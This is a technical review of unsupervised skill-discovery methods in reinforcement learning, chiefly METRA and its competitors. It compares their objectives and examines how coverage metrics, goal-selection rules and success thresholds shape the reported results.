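Park and colleagues, in the METRA paper, trace static skills to the definition of mutual information, which is a KL divergence:

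I(S;Z) = KL( p(s,z) ‖ p(s)p(z) )

The first distribution pairs each state with the code that produced it. The second pairs states and codes at random. KL divergence compares only the probability of each pair under the two distributions, which is why distance plays no part. METRA's replacement is a Wasserstein distance:

I_W(S;Z) = W( p(s,z), p(s)p(z) )

This quantity grows as the states of different skills move further apart. It is hard to compute directly, so Park and colleagues use an equivalent form. They look for a function f(s,z) that scores the true pairs as far above the random pairs as possible, while never changing by more than the distance between its inputs.

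They then simplify f to φ(s)·z, where φ is a learned embedding that turns a state into a vector of the same size as the code. They also consider only the last state of each run, and use codes that average to zero, which removes the term for random pairs. What remains is a sum over the steps of a run:

Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z

The objective still requires a choice of distance. According to Park and colleagues, their 2022 method fits the same formula with Euclidean distance, and *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) also derives different methods by changing the distance. METRA uses temporal distance because Euclidean distance between camera images often means little.

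This leads to the constraint ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ ≤ 1 whenever s' is one step from s. A path of k steps can then move the embedding by at most k, so states further apart need no separate constraint.

During training, METRA collects runs, adjusts φ to stretch along the directions of the codes within the limit, and trains the policy with the reward

r = (φ(s') − φ(s))·z

Without discounting, these rewards add up over a run to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z. For codes of length 1, the total cannot exceed the temporal distance between the first and last states. A robot that holds a pose five steps from its start can therefore earn at most 5, however long it stays there, while one that ends up 200 steps away can earn up to 200. Under DIAYN, a robot holding a recognisable pose keeps earning reward at every step. METRA covered more of the state space than earlier skill-discovery methods in most of its tests.

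Temporal distance removes the problem of units but has other limits. The number of steps between two states can depend on the direction of travel, but distance in the embedding is symmetric, so φ can place the states no further apart than the shorter trip. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 to climb back, φ can place the top and bottom at most 1 apart. The embedding also has few dimensions, and these tend to capture whatever spreads out furthest in time. That suits locomotion, but it could neglect a useful behaviour that takes only a few steps. An evaluator should also not use φ to measure METRA's own skills, since φ and the policy were trained on the same objective.

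### Can mutual information explain METRA's success?

Zheng and colleagues argue that mutual information can largely explain METRA's results without any appeal to Wasserstein distance. Their argument has three parts.

The first concerns METRA's constraint, which is enforced with a single penalty weight for all transitions. Zheng and colleagues argue that it therefore limits only the average squared step length, and they prove that this average equals 1 at the optimum. After 20 million steps of training on Ant, they measured an average of 0.9884. Individual steps varied, and they conclude that φ does not stay within the limit everywhere. If so, the bound on the reward for a pose holds only approximately in practice.

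METRA's published loss caps the credit for any step within the limit at a small constant ε, which Zheng and colleagues leave out of their proof because it is only 0.001. But a small cap stops short steps from making up for long ones, so the published loss is stricter than the version they analyse. However, changing ε made little difference to coverage in their tests (with two seeds), which suggests that METRA's success does not depend on the exact value of ε.

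Next, they compare METRA's loss for φ with a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions:

I(S,S';Z) ≥ E[(φ(s') − φ(s))·z] − E[log E_{z'} exp((φ(s') − φ(s))·z')]

The first term pulls each step towards its own code, and the second pushes it away from randomly drawn codes z'. METRA's loss has the same first term, and its penalty on squared step length approximates the second. The predicted coefficient of this penalty is 1/(2d) for d-dimensional codes. For d = 2, the predicted value is 0.25 and the measured value is 0.2309.

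The third part concerns the policy. METRA rewards it with the first term alone, omitting the second, which Zheng and colleagues call "anti-exploration" because it would subtract more for longer steps in the embedding. They show that METRA's policy objective is approximately a lower bound on I(S,S';Z) − I(S,S';φ(S') − φ(S)), a form known as an information bottleneck, so they do not reduce METRA to plain mutual information either.

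Contrastive successor features (CSF) is a method based on this analysis. It learns φ from the contrastive bound and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. To train the policy, it predicts the total future change in φ as a vector (the "successor features") and multiplies that vector by the code. CSF has three fewer settings to tune than METRA and adds one, ξ, which weights the bound's second term. On state coverage, CSF matched the best earlier methods on four of six tasks. It clearly beat METRA on Robobin, a robot-arm task, and fell behind on Quadruped.

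Their ablations, which change one component at a time and measure coverage on Ant, show what the method depends on:

| Change | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|
| Replace METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound | Full performance retained |
| Put the anti-exploration term back into CSF's reward | CSF fails to discover skills |
| Replace the inner product (φ(s') − φ(s))·z with one of three other forms | "Catastrophic" drop |
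| Set ξ to 2, 5 or 10 | Higher coverage |
| Set ξ to 0.5 or 1 | Lower coverage |

The first result is good evidence that METRA does not need its particular constraint, at least on Ant. The other results are harder to reconcile with the claim that mutual information explains the success. CSF fails when its policy maximizes the mutual information bound alone. It also does worse at ξ = 1, where the loss for φ is exactly the contrastive bound, than at higher values, where the bound is looser. Mutual information has the same value whatever formula a network uses to estimate it, so the large effect of the inner product suggests that the geometry of the embedding matters too. Zheng and colleagues partly accept this, since they suggest using changes between states encourages coverage.

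Both sides therefore agree that maximizing I(S;Z) alone may not produce skills that cover much of the state space. They disagree about whether to replace mutual information or modify it, and later papers have not settled the question. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) strengthens the theory behind CSF with a proof about the features CSF learns. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still present Wasserstein measures as the answer to mutual information's weakness. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes both accounts without choosing between them.

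A more decisive test would need an environment where some single steps change the state far more than others. A limit on average step length would let φ lengthen the large steps by shortening the rest, while a strict limit on every step would not. If the strict version reached many more states, that would favour METRA's explanation. If both did equally well, temporal distance would probably matter less than the form of the reward.

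## Measuring how much of the state space the skills cover

Both sides of the debate over METRA judge skills largely by state coverage, the number of different regions of the environment that an agent reaches. A robot that only poses in place reaches one or two regions, however distinct its poses are, so coverage can reveal static skills that pass a classifier test. But coverage results for the same skills can differ greatly depending on which trajectories evaluators count and how they divide up the environment.

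### Policy, queue and total coverage

In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues measure coverage for Ant, Quadruped and Humanoid by dividing the ground into square bins, 1 by 1 in the simulator's units of length, and counting the bins that any trajectory enters. HalfCheetah only moves forwards and backwards, so its bins are intervals of length 1 along the x-axis. In Kitchen, where a robot arm works from camera images, they count how many of six predefined tasks the arm happens to complete. The tasks involve a kettle, a microwave, a light switch, a hinged cabinet, a sliding cabinet and a stove burner.

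They apply these counts to three sets of trajectories:

| Measure | Trajectories counted |
|---|---|
| Policy coverage | 48 runs of the current policy with deterministic actions, each with a randomly drawn skill |
| Queue coverage | The latest 100,000 training trajectories |
| Total coverage | Every training trajectory so far |

Total coverage never falls, so it is useless for detecting overoptimization. Suppose an ant walks to 500 bins early in training but later only holds poses in one bin. Its policy coverage drops to 1 while its total coverage stays at 500. Total coverage also counts a bin the ant tumbled into once the same as a bin one of its skills reaches every time.

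Queue coverage can fall, but slowly. METRA collects eight trajectories per epoch (one round of data collection and training), so replacing the whole queue takes 12,500 epochs. Until then, some of the ant's old walks could still count toward coverage.

Park and colleagues used total coverage to compare METRA with pure exploration methods, which reward an agent for finding new states and mostly don't learn skills. Such an agent may visit different places at different points in training, so coverage measured from a single snapshot of its policy would be lower than what it had found overall. Total coverage is a reasonable measure of how varied an agent's data is, which matters if another policy will learn from that data, but a poor measure of what the agent can still do on demand.

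In Kitchen, most methods also reached the maximum total coverage by completing all six tasks at some point, so Park and colleagues reported queue and policy coverage instead.

Policy coverage is the best of these measures for finding collapsed skills because it tests the current policy. However, the protocol draws skills at random even in Kitchen, where METRA has only 24 codes, so 48 draws miss about three of them on average.

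Skills can also have high policy coverage without filling the area they span. If 48 skills run in straight lines at evenly spaced angles, neighbouring paths are more than one unit apart by the time they are 8 units from the start, and beyond that point they leave gaps between them. Skills that run twice as far therefore enter roughly twice as many bins, although they span four times the area.

### How the methods compare

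Park and colleagues compared METRA with four other skill-discovery methods: DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD (their own 2022 method, which maximizes Euclidean distance). METRA had the highest policy coverage in most of the five environments. It was the only method that learned to move around in the camera-based Quadruped and Humanoid tasks. LSD learned to move in Ant and HalfCheetah, where the agent receives positions and joint angles.

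METRA also had better coverage than the exploration methods in most environments, even though the total coverage metric favours exploration methods. The exploration methods did reasonably well in Kitchen but failed to explore Ant and Humanoid fully. Park and colleagues compared their coverage with METRA's by running time, because the methods used different underlying algorithms. A method's score therefore depended partly on how quickly its code could gather data.

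METRA did less well in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, which tests it on mazes and robot manipulation. The paper's own method, LEADS, estimates how likely each skill is to visit each state. It then steers each skill towards states that the skill can reach but that earlier policies rarely visited. Each skill-learning method had six skills, and all methods had five seeds. The table shows some of the final scores, as a percentage of the highest coverage that any single run achieved in that environment:

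| Method | Hard maze | Fetch-Reach | Fetch-Slide | Finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND (exploration only) | 30.8 | 17.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| NGU (exploration only) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.8 | 74.6 |
| DIAYN | 43.8 | 68.2 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| METRA | 54.8 | 68.7 | 50.7 | 80.0 |
| CSD (distance-based, like LSD) | 64.0 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 93.0 |
| LEADS | 90.8 | 88.6 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

METRA beat DIAYN in the maze and in Finger, but the two were almost level in the Fetch tasks, where a robot arm moves its gripper or slides a puck. One likely reason for the near-tie in Fetch-Reach is that coverage there counts gripper positions. The arm's base is fixed, so a new pose usually puts the gripper in a new position. Skills that would count as static on Ant can therefore score well.

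Some of the gaps are also less certain than they look. LEADS beats CSD by almost 18 points in Fetch-Reach, but with five seeds the p-value is about 0.09. The main table also leaves out HalfCheetah, which the paper reports in an appendix. LEADS performed poorly there because it could not estimate which states its skills visited, so averaging coverage over the environments in the main table would make it look more reliable than it is.

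### How bins and boundaries can reverse a ranking

Consider two sets of 48 skills, each run for 200 steps. The skills in the wandering set mill about near the start, and together they pass through every part of a 10-by-10 square centred on it. The skills in the running set go in straight lines for just under 40 units, but only north, south, east or west, so 12 codes share each path. With bin edges on whole multiples of the bin width, the counts are:

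| Bin width | Area counted | Wandering set | Running set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Everywhere | 1,600 | 639 |
| 1 | Everywhere | 100 | 159 |
| 10 | Everywhere | 4 | 15 |
| 1 | Within 5 units of the start on each axis | 100 | 19 |

The running set covers more bins than the wandering set at METRA's bin width, but fewer when the bins are smaller. Halving the width quadruples the wandering set's count, because its skills fill an area, but only doubles the running set's count, because its skills trace lines. The running set also covers fewer bins if the evaluator ignores everything far from the start. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results could make either set score higher.

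The same grid could also make a set of static skills look slightly mobile. If the robot starts where four bins meet, it can enter all four by shifting its weight. An evaluator can avoid this by starting the robot in the middle of a bin.

*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* introduces GISD, a version of METRA that builds in the environment's symmetries, such as an ant being able to walk east the same way it walks north. The evaluation samples 48 skills and reports the fraction of grid cells they visit. For Ant, it counts only cells within 30 units of the origin on each axis, because the goals in the later tasks never lie further away.

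Counting coverage only within this region ties the measure to a task, but the last 20 units of a 50-unit run don't count. A region that suits one task can also be too small for another. In one of their tests, Park and colleagues set Ant goals up to 50 units away on each axis. GISD covered more than METRA, the only other method compared, in both Ant (four seeds) and Quadruped (five seeds). The Quadruped floor had a new colour pattern, so those scores are hard to compare with the ones in the METRA paper.

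Dividing by the best run's cell count, as the LEADS evaluation does, can hide a collapse that affects every method. If the best run entered only three cells, it would still score 100%. A method's percentage also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose METRA enters 507 cells and the best LEADS run enters 1,000, so METRA scores 51%. If the evaluator drops LEADS and the best remaining run enters 700 cells, METRA scores 72% with the same skills. Publishing the raw counts too, including the count for an untrained policy, would fix both problems.

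Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, divide each maze into 10 by 10 buckets, whatever its size. A bucket is therefore 0.5 units wide in their smaller two-dimensional mazes, 1 unit in the hard one, and 0.7 or 0.8 units in the Ant mazes. Their method, DISCO-DANCE, finds the skill that ends nearest to unexplored territory and trains less distinct skills to follow it. The scores, averaged over ten seeds, are the number of buckets reached out of 100:

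| Method | Empty 2D maze | Bottleneck 2D maze | Empty Ant maze | Π-shaped Ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 100.0 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 22.5 |
| SMM (adds a reward for rarely visited states) | 100.0 | 54.8 | 99.5 | 25.4 |
| UPSIDE (from *Direct then Diffuse*) | 99.0 | 78.9 | 74.5 | 29.9 |
| DISCO-DANCE | 100.0 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 39.0 |

The empty 2D maze is too easy to show differences between the methods, but the harder mazes do show them. If walls fill some of the buckets in the harder mazes, even a perfect skill set could not score 100 there.

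DIAYN's scores here are consistent with the finding that it learns static skills, because neither set-up gives such skills much chance to appear. In the 2D mazes, the agent's position is its entire state, so it has no posture to vary. In the Ant mazes, Kim and colleagues gave every method's discriminator the x-y coordinates. These experiments are still a good test of whether skills get past obstacles.

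### What x-y coverage leaves out

Ant's state has 29 dimensions, and x-y coverage measures only two of them. Park and colleagues argue that pure exploration methods struggle on Ant because there are endless combinations of joint angles and positions to try. An agent could keep finding new leg configurations without ever leaving the start, and by x-y coverage it would look as collapsed as a robot that holds a single pose.

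This variety is of little use for crossing a room, but it could help a robot that has to step over cables or stand up after a fall. With a discrete set of codes, METRA also learned skills other than locomotion, such as backflips and static postures, but a backflip that lands where it started adds almost nothing to x-y coverage.

In Finger, by contrast, the LEADS evaluation counts combinations of the finger's two joint angles and the angle of the object it turns, so a new joint configuration counts as a new region. The same kind of behaviour can therefore count fully towards coverage in one benchmark and not at all in another. Comparing coverage scores requires knowing which variables define a region and who chose them.

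### Coverage does not measure control

Coverage pools the trajectories from all skills, so it ignores which code produced which outcome. In the example above, the running set covered more bins than the wandering set at METRA's bin width, even though its 48 codes produced only four different behaviours. A single code that led in one of those four directions at random on each of 48 runs would very probably have covered the same number of bins.

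Policy coverage also doesn't show whether a skill still works from a different starting point. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* tests this on METRA. During training, the robot always started at the origin. When the researchers moved the starting position, the same skill codes no longer produced consistent trajectories. They attribute this to the policy using absolute position as an input, and conclude that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for reusable skills.

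The paper also shows that the behaviour a single METRA code produces changes during training. Queue and total coverage can therefore include a region that a code reached early in training, even if that code now leads somewhere else, which is another reason to distrust them as evidence of control.

A stricter version of policy coverage would count a region only if some code reaches it reliably. For example, the evaluator could run each code ten times from slightly different starting positions and require the same code to end in the region, measured relative to the start, in at least eight runs. This would remove chance visits and most inconsistent skills, but not duplicates, because two codes can reliably reach the same place. The evaluator should therefore also report how many codes share each region.

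Even reliable coverage might not predict how easily an agent can learn a new task. In Kim and colleagues' U-shaped Ant maze, UPSIDE covered 63.6 buckets, second only to DISCO-DANCE's 68.3. After further training to reach the far end of the maze, UPSIDE succeeded in only 5 of 20 seeds and DISCO-DANCE in all 20. Kim and colleagues attribute UPSIDE's failures to its policy structure, which makes the agent run a chain of earlier skills before it reaches the one still being trained.

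### When the training objective already seeks coverage

x-y coverage is a useful independent check on DIAYN, because DIAYN's objective doesn't include distance. It is much less independent for METRA, whose objective rewards temporal distance, because on open ground the states farthest apart in time are mostly far apart in space too.

Park and colleagues plotted the embeddings that METRA learned with two-dimensional codes for Ant and the camera-based Humanoid. Both embeddings represented the robot's x-y position, so the reward was close to the distance travelled in the direction set by the code. High x-y coverage therefore mostly confirms that METRA optimized its objective, just as high accuracy from a freshly trained classifier mostly confirms that DIAYN optimized its own.

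METRA received no signal that position mattered, and it had to infer Humanoid's position from images. Its coverage is still strong evidence that an agent can discover locomotion without a task reward, but weaker evidence that the skills are useful for anything besides travelling.

Other methods also train on something close to coverage. LEADS directly favours states that earlier policies rarely visited, and DISCO-DANCE sends skills towards sparsely visited regions. On Ant, GISD restricts its embedding to features that turn with the robot, which emphasizes walking in a chosen direction. All three papers then use coverage as evidence that their method works better.

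Kim and colleagues found that replacing DIAYN's reward with LSD's distance-based one raised coverage in the Π-shaped Ant maze from 22.5 to 38.8 buckets, almost as many as DISCO-DANCE covered. Combining LSD with DISCO-DANCE's guidance raised coverage to 45.8.

Coverage can influence a method even when the objective doesn't include distance. Zheng and colleagues compared design choices for CSF by their x-y coverage on Ant. If researchers keep the version with the highest coverage, they are optimizing coverage by hand, and a high final score on the same environment is partly a result of that selection.

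Overoptimization may not show up in x-y coverage. Suppose further training of METRA's skills makes the robot run faster and further, but it loses the ability to stop where it should. The trained score and x-y coverage would both rise while the skills became less useful for precise tasks.

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes a variant of METRA's reward that does not always favour going further:

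r = 1 / (1 + σ‖(φ(s') − φ(s)) − z‖²)

Here φ is METRA's embedding, and σ sets how sharply the reward falls as the agent's step in the embedding differs from the code z. The reward is highest when the step matches the code in both direction and length, so a short code rewards a small movement. The full objective mixes this reward with METRA's original one. An agent that can move slowly on demand has more control than one that always runs, but it would probably score lower on x-y coverage.

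A better check on a distance-seeking method measures something its objective does not favour. Kitchen's six tasks come closer to this than x-y bins do, because people chose them for their meaning and not for how long they take to reach. But six tasks give only a coarse measure of coverage.

### Covering other variables and counting side effects

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, measure coverage over the agent's whole state in a small grid world called FourRooms. The state is the agent's position plus four yes-or-no variables, one for each tool the agent can pick up, which give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of tools. An agent that visits every square except those with tools reaches nearly every position but only about a sixteenth of the states.

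They also test skills in sequence. For each chain length, they run every possible chain of skills from a given starting state and calculate the fraction of all states in which at least one chain ends. They repeat this for ten random starting states, then take the area under the curve of coverage against chain length. The score is higher when skills combine well, such as one that fetches a hammer and another that fetches a wrench. The method is practical only in small environments, because 16 skills already give 65,536 chains of length four.

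Their method gives each skill a target variable. The skill earns the usual skill-discovery reward for controlling its target, minus a penalty for changing anything else. This improved coverage for all three algorithms they tried:

| Algorithm | Area under the curve, original skills | Area under the curve, focused skills |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 |

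Much of the gain probably comes from telling the algorithm which variables exist and assigning two skills to each tool. DUSDi, an earlier method that also assigns skills to variables but doesn't directly penalize side effects, achieved similar coverage.

More coverage is not always better. In a second grid world, ForageWorld, the agent collects resources and can destroy three plants by walking over them. Each plant is either intact or destroyed, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Destroying plants therefore takes the agent to states it would not otherwise reach, and a measure of coverage over the full state would count this damage as variety.

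Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore also define a skill's side effects. These are the expected number of non-target variables that differ between the state where the skill starts and the state where it ends:

side effects(s₀) = Σ Pr(s_T | s₀) × (number of non-target variables that changed)

The sum runs over all possible final states s_T. Suppose a skill's target is one of the resources. If the skill always ends away from its starting square and destroys one plant in 3 out of 10 runs, its side effects total 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. A focused skill would collect the resource, avoid the plants and return to its starting square.

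DUSDi tries to prevent side effects by minimizing the mutual information between each part of the code and all the variables outside that part's target. This penalty misses side effects that all the codes share. If a robot knocks over a cup of coffee under every code for moving its gripper, the state of the cup carries no information about the code, so the penalty is zero.

The difference affected performance on later tasks. In ForageWorld, where agents had to collect resources without destroying plants, those with focused skills did much better than those with DUSDi skills. In a third world, MudWorld, agents had to collect treasure while leaving fewer than five muddy squares, and only those with focused skills succeeded. Agents whose focused skills were trained without the side-effect penalty also failed in MudWorld.

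Colaço Carr and colleagues also trained agents on a flawed task reward that left out destroyed plants or muddy squares. Agents with DUSDi or ordinary skills maximized the flawed reward and did worse on the real task as a result, while agents with focused skills still did it well. This is good evidence that the choice of skills can limit the harm from a badly specified reward, at least in small grid worlds with known variables.

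The side-effect measure would need changes before an evaluator could use it on a robot like Ant. It counts any difference in a variable as one full side effect, and almost every movement slightly changes many joint angles and velocities. The evaluator would have to decide which changes matter and how large they must be to count. The measure also compares only the first and last states, so it would miss a collision if everything ended up back in its original place.

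## Testing the skills on goals and tasks without retraining them

Coverage measures where an agent's skills go, but someone who wants the robot at a particular spot still has to find the code that takes it there. Zero-shot goal reaching tests whether they can. The skills get no further training:

1. Draw a goal g at random from a fixed region, using the same goals for every method.
2. Turn the goal into a skill code with a selection rule.
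3. Run the policy for a full episode, either keeping that code or recomputing it as the agent moves.
4. Record how far the agent's final state is from the goal, and whether that distance is small enough to count as a success.
5. Repeat for many goals and every training seed.

Static skills should do badly on this test, because holding a pose won't move a robot across a room. But skills can score badly for other reasons, and static skills can pass if the goals are too easy.

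### How a goal becomes a skill code

METRA and LSD both train the policy to move in the direction of the code, as measured in the learned embedding φ. To reach g from the current state s, the evaluator gives the policy the direction from one to the other:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

Suppose φ(s) = (2, 1) and φ(g) = (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the code is (0.6, 0.8). If the robot then stumbles to (5, 3) in the embedding, the remaining difference is (0, 2) and the rule now gives the code (0, 1). If the robot kept the original code, it would miss the goal by 1.2, even if it ran perfectly straight from there.

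Park and colleagues recompute METRA's code at every step in locomotion tasks. In Kitchen, they keep the first code for the whole episode because that worked better. When the codes form a finite list, each code has its own dimension of the embedding, and the rule picks the code whose dimension has the largest difference. For a difference of (−1, 4, 2), it picks the second code.

To justify the direction rule, Zheng and colleagues assume that all directions are equally likely beforehand and model the probability of a code, given the current state and the goal, as proportional to exp((φ(g) − φ(s))·z). This probability is largest when z points the same way as φ(g) − φ(s), so the rule picks the most probable code. However, their method learns φ from single steps, while the goal may be hundreds of steps away.

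For DIAYN, Park and colleagues use the discriminator, q(z|g), to pick a code associated with the goal state g. If DIAYN's skills are static, this rule may match only the goal's posture and leave the robot in the wrong place.

They also tested LEXA, a method by Mendonca and colleagues that has no skill codes. One policy explores the environment, and another learns from the resulting data to reach whatever goal it receives. LEXA is a useful comparison because it trains specifically to reach goals.

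### METRA's results on five goal tasks

Park and colleagues compared METRA, LSD, DIAYN and LEXA on five goal tasks, with eight seeds. In the four locomotion tasks, they measured the distance between the goal and the final state. The last column below gives the average distance to a random goal for a robot that never leaves the origin.

| Environment | Range of goals | Form of the goal | Average distance from the origin |
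|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Up to 100 units either way along a line | 18 state variables | 50.0 |
| Ant | Up to 50 units either way on each axis | 29 state variables | 38.3 |
| Quadruped | Up to 15 units either way on each axis | Camera image | 11.5 |
| Humanoid | Up to 10 units either way on each axis | Camera image | 7.7 |

A final distance of 8 would be excellent for Ant but no better than standing still for Humanoid, so final distances should be reported alongside the distance for standing still. In Kitchen, the researchers gave each method six goal images, one per task, and counted the tasks it completed.

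METRA did best on all five tasks. LEXA made real progress on three but struggled on Ant and Humanoid, probably because their dynamics are hard to learn completely. METRA's results are good evidence that its codes can be used to control where the robot goes, which the coverage results could not show. As with coverage, Kitchen is a more independent check than the locomotion tasks, although Park and colleagues chose the selection rule for Kitchen by how well it performed.

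The code specifies a direction but no distance, so a robot may run past its goal. Recomputing the code will turn the robot around, but its final distance from the goal then depends on where it is when the episode ends. Zheng and colleagues instead report the fraction of the episode that the agent spends at the goal. By this measure, METRA and their own CSF did best on Humanoid, with METRA slightly ahead. All the methods they tested scored about the same on HalfCheetah, so a goal test on that robot alone would not have distinguished them.

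### How much the selection rule matters in a maze

*Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces RSD, a method that spends more training on codes that the policy is still getting better at. For each code, RSD estimates how much the policy's expected reward has risen since the previous stage of training, termed "regret". A separate network then proposes high-regret codes for the policy to practise.

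RSD also changes what a code means. Its codes are points in the embedding, and the policy earns a reward for getting closer to the point:

r = ‖z − φ(s)‖ − ‖z − φ(s')‖

The selection rule is then simply z = φ(g), and the code specifies both a direction and a distance.

Zhang and colleagues tested zero-shot goal reaching in two mazes with similar layouts but different scales. Maze2d-large has a simple agent with four state variables, while Antmaze-large has an ant with 29. The researchers spread the goals evenly over the reachable areas and counted a run as a success if the agent ended within a distance of 1 of the goal.

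| Method | Maze2d-large: final distance | Maze2d-large: success | Antmaze-large: final distance | Antmaze-large: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 4.249 | 13.0% | 23.7 | 4.3% |
| DADS | 4.972 | 7.3% | 23.8 | 4.3% |
| LSD | 2.843 | 30.4% | 8.12 | 36.2% |
| METRA, code fixed at the start | 3.335 | 33.3% | 9.90 | 45.0% |
| METRA, code recomputed at every step | 0.658 | 78.2% | 6.76 | 43.5% |
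| RSD | 0.535 | 81.1% | 6.42 | 50.7% |

The two METRA rows differ only in how often the evaluator computes the code, but success in Maze2d-large rises from 33.3% with a fixed code to 78.2% when the code is recomputed. An evaluator who tested only the fixed code could have blamed the skills for failures that came mostly from the selection rule.

In Antmaze-large, recomputing the code reduced the ant's average final distance from the goal by about a third, but the success rate (how often the ant ended within 1 unit of the goal) fell slightly. Reporting only one of the two measures would therefore be misleading.

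RSD beats the better METRA variant by 2.9 percentage points in the first maze and 5.7 in the second. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so the evidence that RSD has better skills than METRA is weak. The evidence that DIAYN and DADS have worse skills is much stronger, since they also struggle to get past the first corner in the coverage curves. The exact size of their deficit is less certain, because the paper describes all the baselines as using the direction rule with φ, which is not the rule that Park and colleagues used for DIAYN.

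RSD covered less of the open ground in Ant than METRA or LSD did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to its codes, which include short trips as well as long ones, so the policy has more to learn in the same time. Lower coverage could therefore come with finer control, but they did not check this by running the goal test on open ground.

### Training a controller on top of frozen skills

Many tasks need several skills in a row. For example, a robot may have to run to one place, turn and run to another. For these tasks, the frozen-skill test trains a second policy, the controller, on the task reward. At regular intervals, the controller receives the state and some information about the task, and picks a skill code. The skill policy then carries out that code until the controller picks again. Unlike in finetuning, the skill policy's weights never change.

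In Park and colleagues' version, the controller picks a skill every 25 steps for Ant and HalfCheetah, and every 50 for Quadruped and Humanoid. With episodes of 200 and 400 steps respectively, that makes eight decisions per episode. They used five tasks:

| Task | What the agent must do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahGoal | Reach a goal up to 100 units away in either direction | 10 |
| QuadrupedGoal | Reach a goal up to 7.5 units away on each axis | 10 |
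| HumanoidGoal | Reach a goal up to 5 units away on each axis | 10 |
| AntMultiGoals | Reach four goals in turn, each up to 7.5 units from the ant's current position on each axis | 2.5 per goal |
| HalfCheetahHurdle | Jump over a series of hurdles | 1 per hurdle |

Coming within 3 units counts as reaching a goal. In AntMultiGoals, the ant has 50 steps per goal before the next one replaces it.

With four seeds, METRA scored best or nearly best on all five tasks. Zheng and colleagues repeated HumanoidGoal and HalfCheetahHurdle with ten seeds and found that METRA and CSF performed about equally well, ahead of the other methods. The hurdle task is especially informative because neither METRA's objective nor x-y coverage directly rewards jumping. A skill set that does well on it contains something useful besides running, or at least running that a controller can turn into jumps.

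### What a failure can mean

An agent may miss its goals because its skills have collapsed, because the selection rule picked the wrong code, or because the goals are unlike anything in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar goals cause some of the errors in Antmaze-large. Because the state has 29 variables, a goal is more likely to lie outside φ's training data, and φ may then point the ant in the wrong direction from the start.

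The starting state can be unfamiliar too. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* trained controllers on frozen skills under two conditions. In one, the robot always started at the origin, as it had in pretraining. In the other, it started at a random position, at least 3 units from the goal. The paper compares METRA with its own method, GenDa, whose policy sees a compressed version of the state that leaves out much of what φ already captures, such as position. These are the average success rates over four seeds:

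| Robot | METRA, usual start | METRA, random start | GenDa, usual start | GenDa, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 52% | 4% | 83% | 68% |
| Quadruped | 81% | 4% | 78% | 35% |
| Dog | 1% | 0% | 55% | 53% |

METRA's Humanoid and Quadruped skills had not collapsed, because a controller could use them from the usual start. They stopped working when the robot started elsewhere. On Dog, the problem looks more like a failure of the skills themselves, since METRA's controller failed even from the usual start and its skills had poor coverage.

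Removing the compressed input from GenDa left its coverage on Quadruped high but reduced its success from random starts. This supports the paper's explanation that the policy relied too heavily on absolute position.

An evaluator can separate these causes by trying every skill and keeping the best:

1. Run every code from the usual start, or several hundred sampled codes if they are continuous, and save the trajectories.
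2. For each goal, find the code whose run came closest. Run that code again with new random actions, so that one lucky run doesn't count.
3. Compare it with the code that the selection rule picked.
4. Test the selection rule on easier goals, taken from the final states of the skills' own runs.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Some skill reaches each goal, but the rule picks others, even for the skills' own final states | A poor selection rule |
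| The rule works for the skills' own final states, but not for other goals that some skill reaches | Goals outside the training distribution |
| Skills reach the goals from the usual start, but not from new ones | Starting states outside the training distribution |
| No skill gets near most of the goals | Collapsed skills, or goals that need several skills in a row |

The last row needs a further check in a maze, because even a good skill set may have no single code that gets around every corner. Running short chains of skills would help distinguish the two explanations.

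The success threshold also matters. Suppose 48 skills run in straight lines at evenly spaced angles, 7.5° apart. A goal 30 units away can lie up to 3.75° from the nearest line, so the best skill may miss it by 30 × sin 3.75° ≈ 1.96 units. This excellent skill set would fail on some goals with a threshold of 1 but pass with a threshold of 3. The evaluator should record the closest approach as well as the final distance, because a skill that runs through the goal and past it has still shown that it can get there.

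Trying many skills also gives each goal many chances of a lucky hit. The untrained control policy should get the same number of tries.

### How a good score can hide a collapse

Goals near the start can make static skills look useful. In HumanoidGoal, the goals fill a square of 10 by 10 units and the success radius is 3. If a robot at the origin gets credit for any goal within that radius, it succeeds on 9π/100 ≈ 28% of goals without moving and earns an average reward of about 2.8 out of 10. The same calculation gives about 13% for QuadrupedGoal and for each goal in AntMultiGoals, but 3% for HalfCheetahGoal.

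Every method gets these automatic successes, so they do not undermine METRA's lead, but a score of 2.8 on HumanoidGoal would not be evidence of walking. An evaluator can avoid the problem by drawing goals only from outside the success radius, or by also reporting the score of a robot that stands still.

A task can also fail to reveal duplicate skills if it needs only a few distinct ones. METRA used 16 codes in HalfCheetah, which can only move forwards and backwards. If eight codes produced the same forward run and the other eight produced the same backward run, a controller could still reach many of the goals by choosing between the two behaviours.

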